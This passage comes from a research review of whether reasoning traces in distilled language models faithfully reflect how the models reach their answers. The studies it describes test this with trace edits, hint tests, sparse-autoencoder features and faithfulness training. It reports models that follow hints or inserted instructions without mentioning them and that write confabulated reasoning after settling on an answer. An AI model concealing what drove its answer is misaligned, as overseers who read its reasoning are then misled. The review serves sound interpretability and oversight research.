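For the two instruction-tuned models, errors spread more often on tasks that were harder for the model. The type of error doesn't explain this. When the researchers changed only numbers, Gemma went wrong in 3.9% of cases on school maths and 64.5% on a harder arithmetic task. Within MMLU, where every question has the same format, Gemma went wrong in between 7.5% of cases (high-school psychology) and 53.7% (global facts).

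Some of the errors on BIG-Bench Hard were scoring mistakes. Two people checked a sample of 35 responses from that benchmark and judged that the model had ignored the altered step in 40% of them. In a separate random sample, they found that errors had spread in 24% of cases on BIG-Bench Hard, 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the trend remained but was less steep.

The R1 student's errors also spread more on the tasks it found harder. Its accuracy before the changes was 52.4% on MMLU, 38.5% on GSM8K and 20.2% on BIG-Bench Hard. But its errors spread far less often than the other two models' on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. Jia and Mu attribute this resistance to reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek trained this model only on R1's outputs, from which it may have picked up R1's habit of checking. The original trace might also have supplied the correct values, because Jia and Mu altered steps in the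 solution that the student writes after its main trace.

### Why the results differ

What is edited makes a large difference. When Jia and Mu changed a step and let a 7-billion-parameter student continue, it reached a wrong answer on MMLU only 2.7% of the time. On Xiong and colleagues' factual questions from MMLU, the same student followed a bare false conclusion 86% of the time, even when it could explain its answer first. The model has time to recover after a changed step, but a false conclusion comes just before the answer and supplies the answer to write. The questions also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the edit alone.

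A further comparison, with a model that isn't a student of R1, shows how much it matters whether the model can keep writing. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, changed a step, deleted the rest and measured the model's preference for the right answer at once. If *LD* is the gap between the scores of the right answer and its strongest rival, their measure is

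100 × (*LD*_original − *LD*_changed) / |*LD*_original|

For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the score was over 96, meaning almost all of the preference had disappeared. When Jia and Mu let the same model continue after a changed step, it went wrong in only 12.4% of cases. The model needed the missing steps, but it could usually rewrite them correctly. The high score is therefore partly due to deleting the later steps, not just to the false step.

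The comparison model matters too. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, tested whether each of two changes significantly lowered a model's accuracy. They replaced its reasoning with random reasoning and, in a separate test, added a wrong suggestion to the question. They named the four possible results as follows:

| | Wrong suggestion has no effect | Wrong suggestion has an effect |
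|---|---|---|
| **Random reasoning has an effect** | Causal chain | Full connection |
| **Random reasoning has no effect** | Isolation | Common cause |

Fu and colleagues treat the causal chain as ideal because the question then affects the answer only through the reasoning. Three models distilled from R1 each fitted it on three of six tasks, as did Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary instruction-tuned model. QwQ-32B and the full R1 each fitted it on five of six. Fu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning improves the causal structure of reasoning and distillation does not.

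This does not necessarily conflict with the findings that R1's students rely heavily on their traces, because random reasoning affected the students' answers in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and task. The students usually missed the ideal because wrong suggestions also affected their answers, not because they ignored their reasoning. The classification is also a poor guide to the strength of an effect. On one logic test, putting random reasoning in the full R1's explanation lowered its accuracy only from 80.7% to 74.0%, but the result still counted as a causal chain.

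The two studies may also score the same tendency in opposite ways. A model that tends to keep its own answer over conflicting text will resist a wrong suggestion in the question, which brings it closer to Fu and colleagues' ideal, but it will also resist a false conclusion in its trace, which Xiong and colleagues count against it. That could explain why QwQ-32B scores well in one study and poorly in the other.

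However, reinforcement learning doesn't reliably make models use their traces more. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that rewarding models based on their final answers did not generally increase the causal importance of their traces. Models could solve many of the paper's tasks without writing any reasoning, so their accuracy could improve even if their answers didn't depend on the trace.

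### Following a hint without mentioning it

A trace can guide the answer without including the reason it led there. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found this when they gave hints to models distilled from R1. When the 7-billion-parameter student switched to a hinted answer on common-sense questions, its confidence in that answer rose over the course of the trace in much the same way whether or not the trace acknowledged the hint.

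In the pens example, a student that sees a professor's suggestion of 30 might write "3 boxes hold 35, minus 5 is 30". Changing the 35 could well change its answer, so the trace would pass an editing test. But a reader would think the student had made an arithmetic mistake and wouldn't know about the professor. A test of causal dependence wouldn't reveal this omission, which is a serious problem for anyone who reads traces to find out what influenced a model.

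Asking the model afterwards why it gave an answer isn't a reliable remedy. Hao and colleagues found that models rarely admitted to following a hateful instruction inserted into their traces. They also tested milder reasons, such as leaving Einstein off a list because propagandists had misused his name. When asked why the name was missing, the full R1 gave the inserted reason in 35% of cases, Qwen3-8B in 14% and the much larger Qwen3-235B in 71%. The study didn't include R1's students, whose rates could be quite different from R1's.

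### Better answers that rely less on the document

A student can also become more accurate while relying less on the evidence. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers. They used on-policy distillation from a fixed 30-billion-parameter teacher, with KL(*S*‖*T*) as the loss. Both models received the same paper.

The researchers tested whether the student used the paper by changing the fact that determined the answer, for instance from a gain of 4.2 points to one of 2.4, and updating every passage that depended on it. A student that uses the paper should then change its answer. The researchers measured how often the student instead kept an answer that had been right for the original paper, which they call evidence bypass. They also checked whether the passages a response cited supported its claims. The table shows results on QASPER, a set of questions about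 papers on language processing.

| Training | Accuracy, original papers (%) | Accuracy, edited papers (%) | Kept old answer (%) | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0 | 44.5 | 20.1 | 69.8 |
| Answers alone | 50.2 | 43.8 | 23.7 | 67.5 |
| Teacher's traces with correct answers | 51.4 | 42.3 | 29.6 | 64.2 |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |

The methods that raised accuracy most on the original papers also lowered it most on the edited ones. On-policy distillation raised accuracy by 3.4 points on the original papers and lowered it by 5.3 on the edited ones, a difference of 8.7 points (95% confidence interval 5.1 to 12.4). Accuracy also rose on the original papers and fell on the edited ones with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and with a second set of questions, drawn from peer reviews.

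The student hadn't simply become more sensitive to changes in the text. When the researchers only reworded the key passage, it kept almost all of its gain. When they deleted the evidence, it said that the paper didn't contain the answer in 14.4% of cases, down from 22.0% before training.

The effect was strongest where the student already favoured the original answer without seeing the paper. Distillation raised the share of original answers from 29% to 49% in the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest, and from 12% to 17% in the quarter where it was weakest.

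Xu and colleagues use a simple model to show why ordinary training can't prevent this. Let *u* be the student's preference for the original answer based on the question alone, and *v* the influence of the paper. The student gives the original answer with probability

σ(*u* + *v*) for the original paper and σ(*u* − *v*) for the edited one, where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

Training on original papers depends only on the sum *u* + *v*. A student that relies on the paper (*u* = 0, *v* = 2) and one that relies mostly on its preference (*u* = 1.5, *v* = 0.5) would both give the right answer 88% of the time. After the edit, the first would repeat the old answer 12% of the time and the second 73% of the time.

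#### Which training choices matter

The researchers then changed one part of the on-policy method at a time:

| Change | Accuracy, original papers (%) | Accuracy, edited papers (%) | Kept old answer (%) | Claims supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4 | 39.2 | 35.8 | 57.0 |
| Slowly updated teacher | 54.8 | 41.5 | 33.2 | 59.1 |
| Faster updated teacher | 51.6 | 39.7 | 35.4 | 57.5 |
| Teacher told which paragraphs hold the evidence | 57.3 | 47.8 | 22.8 | 68.2 |
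| Teacher shown the exact passage | 60.6 | 52.6 | 14.8 | 76.0 |
| KL(*T*‖*S*) | 50.7 | 43.1 | 28.8 | 63.2 |
| KL(*T*‖*S*) with flatter distributions | 48.9 | 45.7 | 24.5 | 66.4 |
| Training on the most uncertain 50% of tokens | 47.2 | 39.8 | 34.1 | 58.1 |
| Training on the most uncertain 25% of tokens | 43.8 | 36.9 | 38.2 | 54.3 |

Showing the teacher the exact passage worked best by far, and the student then did better than the untrained model on all four measures. This probably helped because the passage is also in the student's copy of the paper, so the student can learn to find it. In mathematics, where the student has no copy of the worked solution, privileged information often harmed the student. The method requires someone to mark the relevant passage in every training example.

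#### Training on pairs of documents

Their proposed repair shows the student each question with two versions of the paper that support different answers. A student that ignores the paper and always gives the same answer can be right for at most one of them. Alongside the usual on-policy loss, the researchers add a penalty:

*L*_pair = max(0, *m* − *s*(*a₀* | *x₀*) + *s*(*a₁* | *x₀*)) + max(0, *m* − *s*(*a₁* | *x₁*) + *s*(*a₀* | *x₁*))

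Here *x₀* and *x₁* are the question with each version of the paper, *a₀* and *a₁* are the answers those versions support, and *s* is the average log-probability the student assigns to an answer's tokens. The penalty is zero only when, in both versions, *s* is higher for the supported answer than for the other answer by at least a margin *m*.

With this training, the student scored 51.9% on original papers and 42.7% on edited ones, and kept the old answer 25.9% of the time. It retained 85% of the accuracy gain and recovered 66% of the loss on edited papers. Across both student sizes and both sets of questions, students retained 80% to 85% of the gain and recovered 54% to 66% of the loss. The student still followed edited papers less well than it had before any training.

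Both the penalty and the extra papers matter. When the researchers added the edited papers without the penalty, the student kept the old answer less often (27.2%), but its accuracy on edited papers was only 38.5%, slightly below ordinary distillation, because it often gave up the old answer without finding the new one. Training on the answers to both versions, with no teacher, reached 42.0% on edited papers and 50.5% on original ones. Much of the improvement on edited papers therefore seems to come from seeing different answers to the same question, which doesn't require distillation.

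These experiments test whether a student's answer depends on the evidence, not whether it depends on the trace. A student might write that an edited paper still reports a gain of 4.2 points, then answer 4.2 because of that sentence. Changing the number in the trace could change the answer, even though editing the paper had not. Another student might take the 2.4 directly from the paper without using its trace. The fall in supported claims from 69.8% to 57.0% suggests that distillation weakened the paper's link to both the student's written reasoning and its answers.

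## Do the stated reasons match the model's internal features?

Editing a trace can show that an answer depends on the text, but not that the model computes what the text describes. To check the computation, researchers compare traces with features inside the model. They find that a model's direct answer and its reasoned answer often rely on some of the same features. But the trace can leave out features that seem to matter, and the model can form an answer internally well before it appears in the text. The studies of distillation's effects used models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so they don't show what self-distillation does.

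### Removing the features that two runs share

Wang and colleagues asked whether the features active after a model has reasoned also support its answer when it doesn't reason. They tested five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters:

1. The model answers a question directly, and the researchers record its internal state at the answer position.
2. The model writes a trace for the same question. The researchers feed the question and trace back in and again record the state at the answer position.
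3. They keep the question only if the two answers agree.
4. One sparse autoencoder turns both states into lists of feature strengths.
5. They subtract the features that are active in both lists from the direct run's state and measure how far the answer's probability falls.

If *r* is a state, the autoencoder computes the feature strengths as

*a* = σ(*W*_enc *r* + *b*_enc)

where *W*_enc and *b*_enc are learned numbers and σ sets most of the entries to zero. Because both states pass through the same autoencoder, an entry stands for the same feature in both lists.

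Let *D* and *R* be the sets of features active in the direct and reasoned runs, with strengths *a_D* and *a_R*. The researchers measured the overlap in three ways:

Jaccard overlap = |*D* ∩ *R*| / |*D* ∪ *R*|

Cosine similarity = (*a_D* · *a_R*) / (‖*a_D*‖ ‖*a_R*‖)

Recall = Σ *a_R,i* / Σ *a_D,i*, with both sums over the features *i* in *D*

Suppose 40 features are active when a model answers the pens question directly and 50 are active after it reasons, with 30 in both sets. The two sets contain 40 + 50 − 30 = 60 different features, so the Jaccard overlap is 30/60 = 0.5.

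The causal measure is the fall in probability when the shared features are gone:

*r_D′* = *r_D* − *W*_dec(*a_D* ⊙ *m*)

Δ*p* = P(*ŷ* | *r_D*) − P(*ŷ* | *r_D′*)

Here *m* is 1 for each shared feature and 0 for the rest, ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, *W*_dec turns feature strengths back into the model's activity, and *ŷ* is the answer. If removing the 30 shared features lowers the probability of the answer 31 from 0.82 to 0.31, Δ*p* is 0.51. With the same overlap of 0.5, Δ*p* could be close to zero if the shared features had little effect on the answer.

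#### Overlap is a poor guide to effect

In the real models, the average rank correlation between each overlap measure and Δ*p* was between about 0 and 0.2. Among cases with above-median cosine similarity, 54% also had an above-median Δ*p*, compared with about 50% expected by chance. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B's two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.91, but removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability by only about 0.15.

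The table shows the average Δ*p* across layers on LogiQA and on the school maths problems of GSM8K. For comparison, it also shows the effect of removing randomly chosen features that were active only in the direct run.

| Model | LogiQA, shared | LogiQA, unshared | GSM8K, shared | GSM8K, unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.06 |
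| Qwen3-8B | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Shared features mattered more in every row. The researchers meant to remove equal numbers of shared and unshared features, but LogiQA usually had too few unshared ones. In its direct run there, Qwen3-8B averaged 61 shared features and only 39 unshared ones. GSM8K is a fairer comparison for the Qwen models because they had more unshared features than shared ones on it, and the gap in importance was much smaller.

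Removing the same number of the strongest features in the direct run had almost the same effect as removing the shared ones (0.68 for Qwen3-8B on LogiQA), so the shared features may matter largely because they are strong. Some of them also have little to do with the particular question. When the researchers kept the features that appeared on more than 90% of LogiQA questions and removed only the other shared ones, all of the effect remained for the Qwen models, but only 30% of it remained for Llama.

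The choice of layer changes the result too. On easy science questions, Llama's Δ*p* averaged 0.37 across layers but peaked at 0.81. A single figure for a model's faithfulness can therefore be misleading if the layer isn't reported.

#### What a large fall would mean

Accuracy gains from reasoning can't distort the measure if it includes only questions that the model answers the same way with and without the trace. But this restriction excludes every question where the trace changed the answer, and the model probably needed its reasoning most on those.

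The method also measures features only at the answer position. In the pens example, a feature for 31 would probably be active there in both runs, and removing it would make 31 less likely even if the model had never worked out 36. On multiple-choice tests, Wang and colleagues showed that features for the answer letters were not responsible for the effect, but they did not run this check on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. A large Δ*p* therefore shows that the direct answer relies on features also present after reasoning, but it does not show that those features represent the steps in the trace.

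Low Δ*p* values can accompany visibly bad reasoning. One question asked what a student should measure to find out which soil a plant grows best in. Gemma-2-2B wrote that the student should measure the type of soil, dismissed the options as unrelated, and then chose the correct one, plant height. Δ*p* was 0.18, compared with an average of 0.48 for that model and test. A reader could have noticed the problem without any internal measurement, and the example doesn't show how often Δ*p* reveals problems that readers miss.

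In a small comparison on Llama, Δ*p* correlated at only about 0.1 with tests that edit the trace. Wang and colleagues expected this because the tests measure different things.

#### Features that the trace leaves out

Wang and colleagues also used automatically generated descriptions of features to check whether the traces mentioned the important features. In one LogiQA question about threats to Chinese folk art, Gemma-2-9B correctly concluded that folk culture needs protection, and its trace discussed the crisis facing folk art. Some of the shared features matched this content, but the trace did not mention two others, one for Chinese names written in the Latin alphabet and one for exam-style text translated from Chinese.

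The researchers conclude that a trace doesn't always mention causally important features. This example is weaker evidence than it appears, because they removed all the shared features in a layer together and so didn't show that the translation feature affected the answer by itself. That feature may also represent a fact about the question's wording that no reader would expect a rationale to mention. Omitting a feature for "the professor thinks it's 30" would be much more serious.

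In an earlier method that worked in the opposite direction, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026, *How does Chain of Thought Think?*) took features from a run with a reasoning prompt and inserted them into a run without one. This made the correct answers to school maths problems more probable in a model with 2.8 billion parameters but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. Randomly chosen features also helped, so the useful information was spread across many features.

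Chen and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each of the two kinds of run, so the features from one did not correspond directly to those from the other. Their reasoning prompt was three worked examples followed by the question, and they read the model's state at the last token of the input. Their result is therefore more about how worked examples prepare a model to answer than about whether a trace it has written is faithful.

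### When the answer forms

A trace can also misrepresent when the model reached its answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared two readings after each step. One was whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. The other was whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. For a trace with *T* steps, their score is

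Agreement = (1/*T*) Σ 1(*cₜ* = *wₜ*)

where *cₜ* is 1 if the internal probability is above the threshold after step *t*, and *wₜ* is 1 if the answer has appeared in the text.

Suppose a model solves the pens problem in four steps: there are 3 boxes of 12, that makes 36, someone takes 5, and 31 are left. If the model's internal probability of 31 after each step is 0.05, 0.40, 0.85 and 0.95, these match the stated reasoning at the first and last steps but not at the other two, so the agreement is 50%.

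Across nine models and seven tests, agreement averaged 61.9%. It varied by test, from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on ProsQA, a test of finding paths through a network, to 91.6% for a 7-billion-parameter R1 student on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

A trace that disagrees with the model's internal features may still be faithful. The model in the pens example might work out 31 as soon as it has 36, because the question already contains the 5. Its trace would then give the right steps in the right order, but later than the model computed them. On ProsQA, models scored close to zero without a trace and above 94% with one, even though agreement was low. They needed to write something, but had apparently settled on the answer before it appeared in the text.

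Agreement doesn't prove faithfulness either, because both readings track the correct answer instead of the model's own answer. If the correct answer is 31 but the model settles on 33 early and writes a long trace that ends in 33, neither reading ever detects 31, so every step counts as agreement.

The logit lens can also miss an answer the model has already computed. In one trace, Qwen2.5-14B derived an inequality with 16, the correct answer, on one side, while the lens gave 16 a probability of zero. The probability rose to 1 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum value was 16. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the lens may detect when a model is ready to write an answer instead of when it has computed the answer.

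#### Text written after the answer is settled

In 58.0% of the mismatches the researchers classified, the internal probability barely changed from one step to the next. They describe these as confabulated steps, which continue the reasoning after the model has settled on its answer. In traces where this was the only kind of mismatch, replacing the text of these steps changed final accuracy by 0.2 percentage points.

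Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the trace was cut at one of these steps than when it was cut at a random step. But the researchers cut at the step where the correct answer had the highest internal probability, and that choice probably accounts for part of the advantage.

The 58% figure may include some text that was not written after an early decision. A step also fits the definition if the correct answer has appeared in the text while the internal probability stays low. About 85% of these steps came from traces that did not meet the researchers' test for early commitment, which requires the model to settle on the answer at least two steps before it appears in the text.

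#### Before and after distillation from R1

Li and colleagues compared three models distilled from R1, each with an ordinary Qwen2.5 model of the same size that had the same number of layers and the same internal dimensions. The last column leaves out the test with the largest change at each model size.

| Size | Qwen2.5, agreement (%) | R1 student, agreement (%) | Change (points) | Change without one test (points) |
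|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 72.4 | 71.9 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| 14B | 50.1 | 55.7 | +5.6 | +0.1 |
| 32B | 66.3 | 55.7 | −10.6 | −1.2 |

Agreement hardly changed at 7 billion parameters, rose at 14 billion and fell at 32 billion. Most of the rise came from a test about tracking shuffled objects, and most of the fall came from MMLU-Pro, where agreement dropped from 89.7% to 23.1%. Every model's agreement on MMLU-Pro was either about 90% or below 26%. This split looks more like an effect of how the models format their answers than a gradual change in reasoning. These results don't show that distillation generally makes a trace's timing better or worse.

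Another problem with the 7-billion-parameter comparison is that it mixes the effect of distillation with a difference in starting point. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (Cheng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepSeek trained the distilled student from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized for mathematics, but Li and colleagues compared it with the general instruction-tuned version.

The mix of mismatch types changed more clearly. At 32 billion parameters, steps with little internal change fell from 57.6% of mismatches to 37.4%, while what the researchers call "contradictory states" rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. A step counts as contradictory whenever a confident internal reading disagrees with whether the answer has appeared in the text, so the text doesn't have to support a different answer, despite the name. For example, a step would qualify if the internal reading confidently indicated 31 but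 the text contained only 36.

The researchers also tested whether the internal signal affects the answer. If *h* is the model's state and *d* is the direction for the answer's token, scaled to length 1, they replaced *h* with

*h* − α(*h* · *d*)*d*

On ProsQA, this changed whether the answer was correct in 5% to 8% of cases for Qwen2.5-7B, depending on the layer, and in 25% to 38% for the R1 student. At 32 billion parameters, the largest changes were 30% and 55%, but each model was tested on only 20 questions.

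This experiment compares distilled and ordinary models causally, but the intervention was severe. Setting α to 1 removes the answer direction, and higher values reverse it. The researchers tried values up to 10 and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. At higher values, some outputs endlessly repeated a fragment of the answer, so part of the change in correctness comes from broken text.

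#### Smaller students settle later

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoided one of these problems in *Reasoning Theater* by training probes to predict the model's final answer, right or wrong. The probes combine information from all the tokens up to a given point. The researchers compared them with a language model that read the same part of the trace and judged whether it indicated an answer.

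On MMLU questions, which mostly require recall, the probes could predict the full R1's answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. On harder science questions from GPQA, the probes and the reader improved at nearly the same rate. The difference between their rates was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA.

They repeated the MMLU test on R1's students. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. The probe's results were similar for the 7-, 14- and 32-billion-parameter students, and most of the improvement also came late. Smaller models generally had a smaller gap between the probe and the reader, especially early in the trace.

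Boppana and colleagues take this as a sign that smaller models write more faithful traces, because the questions are harder for them and they have less of the answer worked out in advance. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, since the students differ from R1 in size as well as training. It also measures only whether the final answer is already available. A small model could reach its answer late by a method different from the one it writes down.

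The students' behaviour also gave less support to the probe results. When the researchers interrupted a student and made it answer, its forced answers did not match its final answer more often as the probe's predictions improved. They suggest that the interruption was too unlike the text the students normally write. Alternatively, the probe may have found early signs of an answer that the student could not yet use.

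Words of doubt carried some information in the full R1. On MMLU, reconsiderations, sudden realisations and backtracking were more than twice as common per step in ordinary traces as in those where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. But they didn't reliably occur near a change in the probe's prediction. They may therefore show that the model is uncertain about a question without marking when its internal answer changes.

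### Features that appear after distillation

To find out what distillation adds inside a model, Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, used a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. Each feature has one strength but two output vectors, which describe how it appears in each model. If the vectors have lengths *n*_base and *n*_distilled, the feature's score is

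*n*_distilled / (*n*_base + *n*_distilled)

A score of 0.5 means the models share the feature equally. A feature with length 3 in the distilled model and 1 in the other scores 0.75, and one found only in the distilled model scores 1.

They applied this to R1's students with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Most features scored about 0.5, so distillation left many of the model's existing features in place. The features most specific to the distilled models included one active in passages that questioned earlier reasoning, often at the word "wait", and another active in passages that checked a calculation. The average score was highest for the 14-billion-parameter model, which may mean that larger students develop more new features.

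Baek and Tegmark then removed features that scored above 0.5 and were often active on words such as "Wait" and "Therefore". The distilled models became much less likely to write those words, while the original models hardly changed. Adding one feature's vector to a distilled model made it deliberate at length over 5 − 1.

These interventions show that the features help produce the language of reasoning in the distilled models. The contrast with the original models is partly expected, because a feature that scores above 0.5 has a longer vector in the distilled model, so removing it takes more away there. The researchers measured the probability of the words, not the accuracy of the answers, so the results don't show whether removing the "wait" feature stops a distilled model from checking its work.

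#### Reasoning features or word detectors?

Ma, Liang and colleagues (*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, 2026) give reasons to doubt the labels researchers attach to such features. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated each feature into web text without reasoning.

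Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active, although some of the effects were small. In one of the models, an 8-billion-parameter student of R1, 77 of 100 features responded on mathematics traces, 46 of them strongly. On more general reasoning, 59 responded, 25 of them strongly.

The researchers tested 248 of the remaining features by having a language model look for counterexamples. For each feature, the model wrote text that should activate it without containing any reasoning, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature would stay inactive. None of the 248 passed. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

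Ma and colleagues also explain mathematically why this might happen. Training penalises a sparse autoencoder for using many features at once. In their simplified model, this penalty subtracts λ/2 from the size of every component and sets anything smaller to zero. Suppose λ/2 is 0.2. The word "wait" contributes a constant component of size 1, of which 0.8 survives. The reasoning itself varies from trace to trace, so its contribution, also of total size 1, is spread over 100 directions at 0.1 each (the squares sum to 1). All 100 fall below 0.2 and disappear. If the sizes vary randomly instead of being equal, at most about 5% of the reasoning component's squared size survives, according to the researchers' formula.

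Real autoencoders are more complicated, and the test was strict, since a language model had up to ten rounds to find a few counterexamples. The researchers say their results don't rule out reasoning that is spread over many features, or features that combine a word with part of the reasoning. But the results do show that a feature's activity on reasoning text isn't enough to establish that its label is correct.

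This criticism applies most directly to Baek and Tegmark, who chose features by the words that activated them. It matters less for Wang and colleagues' Δ*p*, because removing a feature tests its effect regardless of how the feature is labeled. But their claim about features missing from the trace relies on automatic descriptions, and a feature described as "cultural heritage" may respond to only a few words.

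The effects of removing a feature can also be hard to interpret, because strong features often support the output in general. Cheng and colleagues suppressed the three most active features in the 7-billion-parameter R1 student while it was writing its trace. Its mathematical formatting got worse, and suppressing one of the features made it write longer, more repetitive text. If the probability of an answer falls after a feature is removed, the model may have lost a reasoning step or may just be writing badly. Removing other features of similar strength helps distinguish these explanations.

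### A before-and-after test for self-distillation

None of the studies cited here applies a causal feature test to the same model before and after self-distillation. Such a test looks practical, since Wang and colleagues used public autoencoders for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, two of the models that Zhao and colleagues trained by self-distillation. One version would work like this:

1. Train two copies of Qwen3-1.7B by on-policy self-distillation on the same problems. Only one copy's teacher sees the solutions.
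2. Train a single autoencoder on the activity of the original model and both copies. An autoencoder fitted only to the original might describe the copies badly, and Δ*p* could then fall for that reason alone.
3. Choose problems with a known intermediate value, such as the 36 in the pens problem. Find features that follow this value when the numbers change but stay the same when the wording changes.
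4. Remove these features just before the model writes its answer. Separately, remove equally strong features that don't follow the value.
5. Repeat the test with each model reading the others' traces as well as its own.

For each model, the step's own effect is the fall in the answer's probability from removing the step's features minus the fall from removing the other features. If these falls are 0.51 and 0.08 before training, and 0.30 and 0.10 afterwards, the effect drops from 0.43 to 0.20.

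If the student still writes "36" in its rationale, this drop suggests that the step now matters less to its answer. The drop could also mean that the student represents 36 with features the researchers missed. They could check by patching in the whole internal state from a run with 4 boxes and seeing whether the answer becomes 43.

Swapping traces between the original model and the student would help locate the change. If the original model relies on the 36 in the student's trace but the student doesn't, training has changed how the model uses the text. If neither relies on it, the change is more likely in the text itself.

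The same set-up could extend the editing test to the internal features of students that no longer write "wait". After changing 36 to 38 in the trace, researchers would look for features that become active only when the number is wrong. If removing those features stops a student from recovering to 31 without a written correction, the student still checks the number but no longer includes the check in its trace.

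## Can distillation be designed to keep rationales tied to answers?

Developers can train a student to take its answer from its rationale, or to mention in its rationale the inputs that changed its answer. Each kind of training improves the behavior it targets, but not the other. A student that relies on its rationale may still leave out a professor's hint that changed its answer. Training it to mention the hint may teach it only which situations reward a mention. The gains usually extend to new questions, but less reliably to new kinds of cue.

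### Making the answer follow the rationale

Ordinary imitation can't ensure that a student uses its rationale to reach its answer. *SCOTT* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore added rationales for wrong answers to the training data. It used ordinary distillation on common-sense and factual questions, with a 20-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students.

They began by improving the teacher's rationales. The teacher saw the correct answer but often justified it badly. Asked whether Sam Harris worships Shiva, it wrote that Harris is a Hindu and Shiva is a Hindu god, then concluded that Harris does not worship Shiva. The researchers therefore made it favour words that fit the correct answer *a* better than a wrong answer *a′*. At each position it writes the token *t* with the highest value of

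log p(*t* | *x*, *a*) + log [p(*t* | *x*, *a*) / p(*t* | *x*, *a′*)]

where both probabilities also depend on the text so far. Suppose "Hindu" has a probability of 0.4 under either answer, so it scores ln 0.4 ≈ −0.92. If "atheist" has a probability of 0.2 when the answer is no and 0.02 when it is yes, it scores −1.61 + 2.30 = 0.69 and wins. With this method the teacher did write that Harris is an atheist. Human judges found that 63% of such rationales supported the answer, compared with 48% of ordinary ones.

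The teacher also wrote rationales *r′* for wrong answers, as if those were correct. The student's loss has a term for each kind:

−log p(*r*, *a* | *x*) − log p(*a′* | *x*, *r′*)

The second term covers only the answer, so the student learns to follow a misleading rationale without learning to write one. As with Xu and colleagues' paired papers, a student can't fit both terms using the question alone. However, a keyword identifies which kind of example the student has. On a yes-or-no question, the student could reverse its usual answer when the keyword signals a misleading rationale, without using the rationale.

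Counterfactual training apparently made students rely more on their own rationales. When the researchers replaced half the tokens in a student's rationale with random ones, accuracy fell further with counterfactual training than without it, on both a five-option test and a true-or-false test. A student trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points on the five-option test, so it had largely ignored what it wrote. When rationales were left intact, accuracy was about the same with or without counterfactual training.

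FRODO, a method from Paul and colleagues, uses two models. One writes the rationale and is trained to prefer correct rationales to counterfactual or irrelevant ones. The other reads the question and the rationale and gives the answer. Its loss includes SCOTT's counterfactual term and another term meant to make the right answer score higher with the correct rationale than with a counterfactual one.

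Giving 3-billion-parameter models a counterfactual rationale lowered their accuracy on StrategyQA, a yes-or-no test, by 39.9 points after FRODO and by 32.2 points after ordinary distillation. On a second test, accuracy fell by 31.2 and 29.2 points. FRODO also raised accuracy on unaltered questions, such as from 63.6% to 68.4% on StrategyQA with 770-million-parameter models.

Both methods make the answer more causally dependent on the rationale, but the student can still ignore the reasoning in it. Paul and colleagues noticed that rationales for multiple-choice questions often contain the answer, and that ordinary students learn to copy it. A counterfactual rationale that names the wrong option also rewards copying. Neither method controls what the rationale includes, so a student swayed by the professor's hint could satisfy both without mentioning it.

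### Rewarding traces that predict the model's other answers

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, target the missing hint directly:

1. The model answers a question that contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without the cue.
2. Another model, the simulator, reads the version with the cue along with the model's trace and answer. It predicts what the model answers without the cue.
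3. If the prediction is wrong, an untrained copy of the model rewrites the trace to state the cue's influence. It has ten attempts to produce a trace from which the simulator predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful traces more likely and the failed ones less likely.

Suppose a model answers 31 to the pens question on its own, but 30 when the professor suggests 30. If its trace with the suggestion reads "36, minus 5, is 30", the simulator will probably predict 30 for the version without the professor. If the trace reads "I get 31, but the professor says 30, so I'll answer 30", the simulator can predict 31. The method does not discourage the model from following the professor.

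For a successful trace and answer *r⁺*, *y⁺* and a failed pair *r⁻*, *y⁻*, the loss is approximately

−*w* log p(*r⁺*, *y⁺* | *x*) − 0.4 *w* log(1 − p(*r⁻*, *y⁻* | *x*))

The weight *w* is 5 if reading the trace changed whether the simulator was right, compared with seeing the answer alone. The method is close to self-distillation because the training text comes from the model and a copy of it with extra instructions. Most of the models were large, but one had 4 billion parameters.

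On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the simulator at first spotted 12% of the cases where a cue had changed the answer of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. After training it spotted 87%, and its false alarms stayed below 3%. Hase and Potts combine the two rates in one score:

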